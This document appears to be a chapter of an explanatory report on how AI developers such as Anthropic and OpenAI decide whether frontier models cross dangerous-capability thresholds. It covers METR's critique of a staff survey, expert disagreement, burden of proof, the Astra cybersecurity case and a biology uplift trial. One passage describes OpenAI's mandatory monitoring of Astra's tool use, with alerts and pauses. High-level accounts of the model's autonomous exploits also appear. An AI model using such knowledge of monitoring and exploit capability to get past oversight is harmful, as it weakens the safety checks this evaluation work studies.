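METR examined the same reasoning in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Most of its criticism concerned the survey.

The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had thought the model had a 40% chance of meeting the threshold, all of them would have chosen this answer, and Anthropic could have reported that they unanimously considered it unlikely. METR recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

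The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. They read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Following up only with the people who gave worrying answers can also bias the result, because it corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose that four of 16 employees believe a model is over the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Six people will answer "over", three of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those six, it corrects the three mistakes and ends up with three answers of "over". It never contacts the fourth believer, who ticked "under" by mistake. Contacting all 16 would have produced the right total. METR had no reason to think that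 Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one unclear.

Sample size is another limit. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random and all had answered accurately, a result of none out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of the wider staff holding the opposite view (at 95% confidence). If none out of 100 had held it, the figure would be 3%. Anthropic did choose this group more broadly than in earlier surveys, which had concentrated on heavy users. Heavy users know the model best, but their work may be unusually easy to automate.

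METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was uncertain whether this made the risk low. If AI did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. An assessor could therefore correctly judge that a model cannot fully automate research and still misjudge the danger.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the original Risk Report, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. But those months of public use had not yet happened when Anthropic decided to release the model in February. By the time METR finished its review on 27 April, Anthropic had already published the system card for a stronger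 model.

### How Anthropic judged later models

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 7 April covers. According to *Section 1* of an unofficial summary, Anthropic found that its models had improved faster than the earlier trend but attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It placed the model below the threshold, with less confidence than before. An unofficial copy of the June card, *claude fable 5*, shows a similar loss of confidence about new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for these weapons, which it calls CB-2, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

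| Model | Automated AI research | New biological or chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Below, mainly because of the staff survey | Below, but less clearly than Anthropic would like |
| Mythos Preview, April | Below, with less confidence | Risk low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Mythos 5, June | Below; METR's testing agreed | Below, but a much less clear judgement |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Risk low; METR's findings agreed | Below, with some uncertainty |
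| Opus 5.5, September | Far from replacing research staff; no sustained doubling of progress | Below; shares several weaknesses of Mythos 5.1 |

The September verdict on AI research sounds more confident than the February one, even though the models had become much stronger. One reason is that Anthropic replaced the threshold about one entry-level researcher less than three weeks after it published the Opus 4.6 card. The current threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic could therefore describe Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026) as "far from" the first condition without saying whether the model could do a junior researcher's job.

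The new wording of the weapons threshold matters just as much, because it requires the model to substitute for a scarce specialist. Until May, the threshold required that a model could "significantly" help a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and that the harm be far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding would have met much of the old threshold, but it is not enough to meet the current one.

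Anthropic also began to judge some models by comparing them with others. In May, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This reasoning is sound as long as the stronger model was below the threshold. If assessors had misjudged Mythos 5, they would have repeated the mistake with Sonnet 5.

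Comparison is weaker evidence when the new model is better. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 "at or slightly above" Mythos 5.1 in AI research. If five successive models each improved by 4% on the one before, each improvement would look slight, but the fifth model would be 22% ahead of the starting model (1.04⁵). In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its biology tests, in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold. For Opus 5.5, it guards against this by also looking for a sustained doubling of progress and checking whether specific weaknesses remain. Such comparisons also need frequent renewal. In November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as its most capable models for "daunting technical work".

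### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Another team of experts could check these judgements by repeating them, but would often lack the evidence. For nuclear and radiological risks, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which evaluates the models and gives the company only high-level results and guidance, so even Anthropic's own experts could not redo the assessment. Anthropic does not publish these results or guidance, so the public cannot see the questions or scores. Detailed lists of dangerous biological capabilities also go only to selected bodies, because attackers could use them to identify the knowledge they most need.

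The secrecy around the staff survey had no such justification, and it hid an important detail from readers of the system card. They knew the result, but they learned about the "<50%" option only because METR had received the questions privately and described them. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but did not use it, and it removed nothing.

Anthropic now promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version left out something essential. They can also check whether the reasoning follows from the evidence, but they are less useful as a second opinion because they have usually seen the company's conclusion before forming their own.

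### How much professionals disagree

Research in other fields suggests that second opinions would often differ. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. They asked underwriters at an insurance company to set premiums for identical customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, another would typically set one of $16,700.

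The book also describes a study in which 208 American federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. Only three cases produced unanimous agreement on whether to send the offender to prison. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by almost four years on the same case.

Unlike judges, capability assessors can discuss a case before they decide, which helps. But noise causes the most misclassifications near a threshold, and in February Anthropic could not say how far Opus 4.6 was from one. Suppose assessors rate models from 0 to 10, the threshold is 7, and each assessor's ratings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. A company that relied on one assessor would wrongly place about 2% of models with a true level of 5 above the threshold, and 31% of models with a true level of 6.5.

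Averaging the ratings of four assessors who work independently would halve the standard deviation and reduce the chance of wrongly placing the second model over the line from 31% to 16%. The gain largely disappears if all four read the same draft and discuss it first, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. A developer could keep more of the gain by asking assessors to write down their ratings before the first meeting.

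### Two panels and twenty models

Raw agreement can make assessors look much more consistent than they are. Suppose two panels separately classify 20 of Alder's models. They agree on 17, classifying 16 as "below" and one as "crossed". Of the other three, two are classified as "crossed" by the first panel only and one by the second panel only.

| | Second panel: below | Second panel: crossed |
|---|---|---|
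| **First panel: below** | 16 | 1 |
| **First panel: crossed** | 2 | 1 |

The panels agree on 17 of 20 models (85%), but a third panel that wrote "below" for every model without reading the files would also agree with the first panel on 17. When most models are clearly safe, assessors can agree often without any skill.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing actual agreement with the agreement that chance would produce. The first panel says "below" 85% of the time and the second 90%. If they made their choices at random in these proportions, both would say "below" for 76.5% of models (0.85 × 0.90) and both would say "crossed" for 1.5% (0.15 × 0.10), which makes 78% in total. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the panels achieve:

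(0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A panel that always writes "below" scores 0. The value of 0.32 is consistent with how little the panels agreed on the cases that matter to a safety team. Of the four models that at least one panel judged to have crossed the threshold, the panels agreed on only one.

Kappa also has faults. It depends on how common dangerous models are. If the panels had agreed that nine models were below the threshold and eight had crossed it, with the same three splits, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. Kappa is also unstable with only 20 models. It would have risen from 0.32 to 0.61 if the second panel had changed its mind about one of the two models that only the first panel judged to have crossed. A developer that published agreement figures would need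 to show the full table of both panels' judgements.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Two panels can agree and both be wrong. METR doubted Anthropic's staff survey partly because of an experiment METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed the saving had been 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Newer tools may well give a different result, but these skilled people misjudged the effect of AI on their own work even after they had experienced it. Anthropic's staff had to make a harder judgement, about what the model could do with software that did not yet exist.

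Experts have also underestimated AI progress. A 2025 review by the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts in its 2022 tournament had given AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, had given it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In another of the institute's studies, biosecurity specialists typically expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. Testing suggested that a model had already done so by the time the study was published.

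The developers overestimated how useful AI was in their daily work, and the forecasters underestimated how quickly it would improve, so a company can't correct for such errors just by adjusting its experts' answers upwards. A panel deciding whether a model could replace a researcher within three months risks making both errors.

### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, developed a way to find out which experts deserve more trust. Before answering the real question, experts answer others from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, such as a model's unpublished test score, an expert gives a best estimate and a range around it that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

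The method gives experts more weight for being well calibrated, meaning the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they claim. It also gives them more weight for being informative, meaning their ranges are narrow, because a wide enough range will almost always contain the truth. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and anyone with very poor calibration gets no weight. The example below assumes 20 test questions, with the remaining answers spread evenly around each expert's estimates.

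| Expert | True values inside the ranges | Calibration score | Information score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Precise | 16 of 20 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 65% |
| Overconfident | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

Suppose Alder now asks the three experts how likely it is that its model could complete nine out of ten tasks on a junior researcher's list. The cautious expert says 20%, the precise one 40% and the overconfident one 5%. A simple average gives 22%, while Cooke's weights give 33%. Without the test questions, the overconfident expert's certainty might have impressed the executives most.

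Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) tested performance weighting on about 530 experts and 580 questions with known answers. It improved predictions by 65% compared with a simple average of the experts' best estimates. Combining everyone's full ranges with equal weights improved them by 46%, so much of the gain did not depend on knowing who the best experts were. A developer could start by asking its 16 respondents for ranges, instead of having them tick a box, and weighting the answers equally.

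Finding suitable test questions is harder in AI safety than in engineering. Alder could test its staff by asking them to predict how last month's model did on projects they have not seen. Someone who predicts these results well may still be a poor judge of whether the next model could help build a weapon, because no known case is similar enough to test that judgement. Cooke's method also needs true answers to score people against. It can improve estimates of what a model can do or how likely an attack is, but the question of whether a risk of 2 in 100,000 is acceptable has no true answer.

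## Who must prove what when the evidence is unclear

Experts with good track records may conclude that there is a 30% chance a model has crossed a threshold. Even if that is the best estimate anyone can make, the developer would still not know whether to apply the safeguards. It needs a default for cases like this, where its assessment has shown neither that the model is over the threshold nor that it is under it.

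In court, the burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. An AI developer can put the burden on showing danger, and apply safeguards only once someone has shown that a model is over a threshold, or put it on showing safety, and apply safeguards until someone has shown that the model is under the threshold. The second choice leads to precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it.

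Who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the wording of the threshold. Suppose the fictional developer Alder has assessed 20 models and accepts a finding either way only if its experts are 90% sure of it. The experts are sure enough to place three models over the threshold and eight under it, which leaves nine unresolved. If Alder applies safeguards only to models shown to be dangerous, three models get them, but if it applies them to every model not shown to be safe, the nine unresolved models get them too, for a total of twelve. Replacing "significantly help" with "greatly help" in the threshold might change the result for two or three models, while moving the burden of proof changes it for nine.

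### Defaults and their cost

Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic could keep using its ordinary protections for a model only if it showed that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in the methods people use to improve finished models. If it could not show this, the explicit default was to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic would then have to check that the model did not need the next level of protection.

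OpenAI's framework is less definite. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study. While that research continues, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards if the model "appears likely" to cross the threshold. A model with a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold would not meet that condition, even though nobody could rule out that it had.

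"Cannot rule out" also needs a standard of proof, since no test can reduce the chance of danger to zero. One way to set the standard is to compare costs. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. They are worth applying when:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, the break-even chance is 5%. Alder should apply them to a model with a 30% chance of being over the threshold, but not to one with a 1% chance. If the safeguards included a halt to development and cost $400 million, the break-even chance would be 40%, and a 30% chance would no longer justify them. A developer can therefore have a sound reason to demand stronger evidence of danger when precaution is expensive. It also has a commercial reason to do so, and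 outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason it acted on.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI had to make this decision in August 2026 about Astra, which was still unreleased. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity, and announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had tested earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for the same abilities and rated none above High.

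OpenAI immediately began isolating Astra's test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

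The doubt about Astra also led OpenAI to require broader monitoring of the model, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra had to be monitored whenever it used tools, while other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol had to be monitored only during evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved tools. When staff receive a highest-priority alert, the burden is on them to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot do so within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

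It is debatable whether OpenAI was already treating Astra as Critical. Its framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI could reply that those controls were the safeguards the rule required. Some of the pauses also had a separate cause, the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra.

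On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. By then it had restarted the largest training run it had paused. The finding affected Astra's release more than its training, because OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers initial access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI had introduced many of the controls on Astra's development in the weeks when it was still unsure whether Astra met the threshold.

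### What the evidence on Astra settled

Astra's most impressive score, 100% on ExploitBench, was the weakest evidence that it had reached the Critical level. ExploitBench is a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it. The test therefore cannot show whether a model can find unknown flaws, which the Critical level requires.

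OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the target flaw, then recalled a different one from the following year and used it to run its own code. So OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers hadn't known about.

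Stronger evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools, but no suggestions for attacking it. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account on a hardened operating system and gained full control within 12 hours.

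Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges from Irregular, an outside security company, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The challenges involved real software and hardware, and Astra's successes included attacks through unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The table compares this evidence with the main words of the threshold's first condition.

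| Words in the threshold | Evidence | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| "Functional zero-day exploits" | Working attacks through unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | Yes |
| "Without human intervention" | Experts gave no ideas, but they noticed the missing protections and asked for a second attack | Nearly |
| "Hardened" | Success in OpenAI's tests, but none against Irregular's fully hardened targets | Only if "hardened" means less than "fully hardened" |
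| "Critical systems" | The browser and operating system are widely used | Left to judgement |
| "Many" | Two products in the expert tests, and some of Irregular's targets | Left to judgement |

A model can also reach the level by carrying out new kinds of attack from start to finish. OpenAI did not say which condition Astra had met, but its public summary matches the first.

The word "many" raises the same problem as Alder's power-station software in the earlier example. The expert tests covered two products, but those products run on a very large number of computers. In another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs, almost all through unknown flaws. That raises the count, although OpenAI says it does not depend on the security of those programs alone. The company may have reasoned that a model that could defeat two well-protected products could defeat many weaker ones. This is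 plausible, but it generalises from a few successes.

OpenAI could justify its controls on 7 August without first deciding how many systems counted as "many", because the burden of proof was on showing safety, and nobody could show that a model with these successes would fail against most other critical systems. If the burden had been on showing danger, a sceptic could have blocked the finding by disputing that one word.

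### Earlier precautionary cases

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections against misuse and theft, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need these protections, but began preparing them because it expected that a later model might. The protections included filters that block dangerous content in real time and more than 100 security controls.

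Anthropic presented its use of the higher standard for Opus 4 as a choice, since its policy allowed it to apply that standard without being sure it was necessary. But the policy also required the higher standard whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, the higher standard was required. This affects when the protections can end, because a company can withdraw a voluntary measure at any time but must produce the missing evidence before withdrawing a required one.

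A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, since the safeguards are the same. But Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A definite finding that the model had reached ASL-3 would also have given Anthropic a stronger case for asking others to act.

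OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent in biology and with GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity.

| Precautionary decision | Area | Level | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | Anthropic kept the protections and was still improving them in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | High | OpenAI still used a precautionary High classification for Astra in September 2026 |
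| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | High | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards with each later release |
| Astra, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | OpenAI found that Astra met the level 25 days later |

OpenAI resolved its doubt about Astra's cyber abilities in less than a month, but was still unsure about biology 14 months after its decision on ChatGPT agent. Security experts can run an attack and see whether it works, while biologists have to rely on written questions or slow experiments with harmless substitutes because they cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon.

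OpenAI used four sets of written questions to assess whether Astra reached the High level in biology, and the model exceeded the indicative threshold on three. On one of those three, it did so only because of how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, but refused many of the others. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper bound on the model's ability, which raised the score to 90%. This scoring rule puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, even before anyone interprets the result.

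In its system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" and added that laboratory studies might change this classification. Elsewhere in the card, it wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology. A reader who saw only the second statement would think OpenAI had established that Astra reaches this level, rather than assumed it as a precaution.

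### A trial that leaves the question open

The best public evidence on whether AI helps novices in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

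The tasks represented the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

These figures don't rule out that AI helped. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

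The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

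Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

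Whether this help is "significant" depends on the definition. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. The table applies Alder's 90% standard to four possible definitions. The first probability comes from the study, and the others are approximations from the study's interval, assuming the uncertainty is log-normal.

| AI help is "significant" if it makes success | Chance that this is true | Safeguards if the burden is on showing danger? | Safeguards if the burden is on showing safety? |
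|---|---|---|---|
| More likely at all | 86% | No | Yes |
| At least 1.5 times as likely | About 41% | No | Yes |
| At least twice as likely | About 13% | No | Yes |
| At least three times as likely | About 1% | No | No |

In the first three rows, the decision depends only on who bears the burden of proof. The result is the same whether "significant" means 1.5 times or twice. The definition matters only if it sets a threshold high enough for the trial to rule out, as in the last row.

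The study also has limits that could make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so someone who completed all of them might still be unable to carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The newest model in the trial was already six months old when they published in February 2026.

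### Does precaution make the threshold meaningless?

If nobody can rule out danger, a developer that always takes precautions will treat every capable new model as over the threshold. Critics can object that the threshold then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones and that the safeguards become routine. This has partly happened in biology. A developer that will apply the safeguards anyway also has little reason to pay for a 640-participant trial to find out whether they are necessary.

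Unnecessary safeguards also do some damage. OpenAI expects its safeguards for Astra to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, the limits would have hindered these defenders without preventing any harm.

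Precaution is also less urgent if a developer can reverse its decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers. This argument is weaker when the first serious misuse could be catastrophic. It also doesn't cover harm during development, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

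The best reply to the critics is that routine safeguards may be what a developer needs if they cost little compared with the harm. Anthropic found that it could apply ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, and said that starting early gave it time to test and improve the protections before it needed them. The break-even chance in the earlier example was 5%, so even a 13% chance that a model doubles a novice's success would justify the safeguards. The developer no longer learns much from the lower threshold, but it can still use the next one to distinguish between its models. OpenAI did this in cybersecurity when it placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and then singled out Astra as possibly Critical.

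This reply is less convincing when the next threshold requires much more expensive measures. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for the Critical level in biology, three of them new. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold on any of them, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on the older test, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. But OpenAI also called the thresholds preliminary and said those for the new tests had been difficult to set. A strict precautionary rule would require OpenAI to show that models below these thresholds lack the dangerous ability.

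Anthropic faced a similar question in June 2026, when it placed Claude Mythos 5 below its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons but called the judgement much less clear than before. Under the default in version 2.2, critics could have asked whether the judgement was clear enough to show that the model was below the threshold. But by then, Anthropic had moved its capability thresholds into a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

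## Thresholds that combine a number with judgement

Under those recommendations, a developer whose model has crossed a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, and Anthropic would like outsiders to judge that argument. This is one way to combine fixed rules with expert judgement. A regulator could also set an acceptable level of risk and have experts estimate the risk, or use a simple measurement only to determine when the experts must start work.

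### A limit on risk

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how much an AI system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

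The simplest way to compare risks of different sizes is by expected harm. By this measure, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of 100 deaths equals a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, because each comes to 0.1 expected deaths a year. Many people would consider the risk of the larger disaster worse, for example because no hospital system could treat so many casualties at once. A regulator can allow for this by plotting a curve that shows, for each number N, how often events that kill N or more people are expected to happen, and setting a limit line that the curve may not rise above.

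Suppose the fictional developer Alder thinks its new model would make three attacks possible. The first would kill 100 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000. The second would kill 2,000, with a chance of 1 in 25,000, and the third would kill 50,000, with a chance of 1 in a million. Together they add 0.18 expected deaths a year (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.05). The table compares the curve with two possible limit lines. Both allow an event with 1,000 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, but the allowed frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths on one line and to the square of that number on the other.

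| Deaths | Estimated yearly chance of at least this many | Proportional limit | Squared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,850 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 24,400 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25,000,000 |

The model stays within the proportional limit for attacks of every size but exceeds the squared limit for the two larger ones. Alder's estimates are the same under both limits, so whether the model passes depends on how much worse the regulator considers one large disaster than several small ones. Science cannot settle that question, and Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set such limits, which also involve trade-offs between harms, benefits and the cost of safeguards.

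A limit also needs a unit. The British figures apply to each plant and the American one to each hour of flight. If an AI regulator allowed each model to add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, a developer with ten such models in use could add a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,000.

### Who estimates the risk

Suppose the regulator limits the chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people to 1 in 10,000 a year. One of Alder's experts estimates the chance at 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit. Another estimates 1 in 30,000, a third of the limit. The experts agree on what the limit means but disagree about whether the risk exceeds it. Ten years without an attack would not show who was right, because the chance of that is 99.7% on the first estimate and 99.97% on the second.

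Aviation engineers face equally rare events, but they can estimate how often these happen from component failures they have observed. If a plane has three independent computers and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three should fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours (0.001³). This estimate is too low if a single fault can disable all three, but engineers know to look for such faults. Attackers are less predictable than computers because they choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve.

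Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mostly on the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on risk to determine which safety measures are adequate.

Alder could do this for a known weapon. Its limit lets the model add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack each year. Its analysts believe that 20 groups a year would try to make the weapon and that 1 in 1,000 of them would obtain the materials and avoid the police. The model may then raise a group's chance of completing the technical work by half a percentage point:

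0.0001 ÷ (20 × 0.001) = 0.005

If only two groups would try, the capability threshold allows the model to raise the chance by five percentage points instead of half a point. This tenfold difference comes from an estimate of how many terrorist groups would try, which Alder's laboratory staff cannot check. Half a point is also far too small an effect for a trial like the 153-person laboratory study to detect.

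The exercise still has some value, because Alder has to write down why it put the capability threshold where it did. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance could also prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but they warn that it may create an incentive to produce low estimates. If Alder's model raises the chance of completing the work by 1.5 points, the added risk is three times the limit with 20 groups and just under the limit with six. An executive who could not change the limit might look for reasons to estimate that there are only six groups.

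### Breaking the estimate into smaller judgements

Outsiders could spot that kind of adjustment more easily if Alder published each part of its estimate. It could do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events in which arrows show which events affect which others. Experts estimate the probability of each event under every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it, and a computer calculates the probability of the final harm.

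*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes such networks for cyber risk. It finds that many developers' thresholds rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios and are weakly linked to real-world evidence. Some of those thresholds contain numbers. Magic's covers a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-day flaws, and one of Meta's covers flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. But a developer could measure either figure without learning how likely an attack is.

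Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away information such as passwords. A small invented network shows how the calculation works. Each message is either convincing or crude. Without AI, 20% of an attacker's messages are convincing, and with Alder's model 80% are. Spam filters let through 20% of convincing messages and 5% of crude ones. Of the people who then receive a message, 5% fall for a convincing one and 0.5% for a crude one. The chance that a message succeeds is:

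Without the model: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.0022

With the model: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0081

The attacker gets 22 passwords from 10,000 messages without the model and about 80 with it. One of Alder's experts might accept all these figures except one, because she expects new filters that use AI to let through only 5% of convincing messages. On her figures, the attacker would get about 20 passwords with the model, slightly fewer than the 22 without it. With the network, the two sides can see that they disagree about spam filters, which they can test. If they had given only total estimates, they might have argued about whether the model was dangerous. The phishing case study covers both the ways AI helps attackers and the countermeasures that use AI.

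Experts can also update a network when new evidence arrives. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write convincing messages in a rare language. Alder runs a test that 80% of capable models would pass and 20% of incapable ones would pass by luck. If the model passes, the chance rises to 63% (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)), and every estimate that depends on it changes too.

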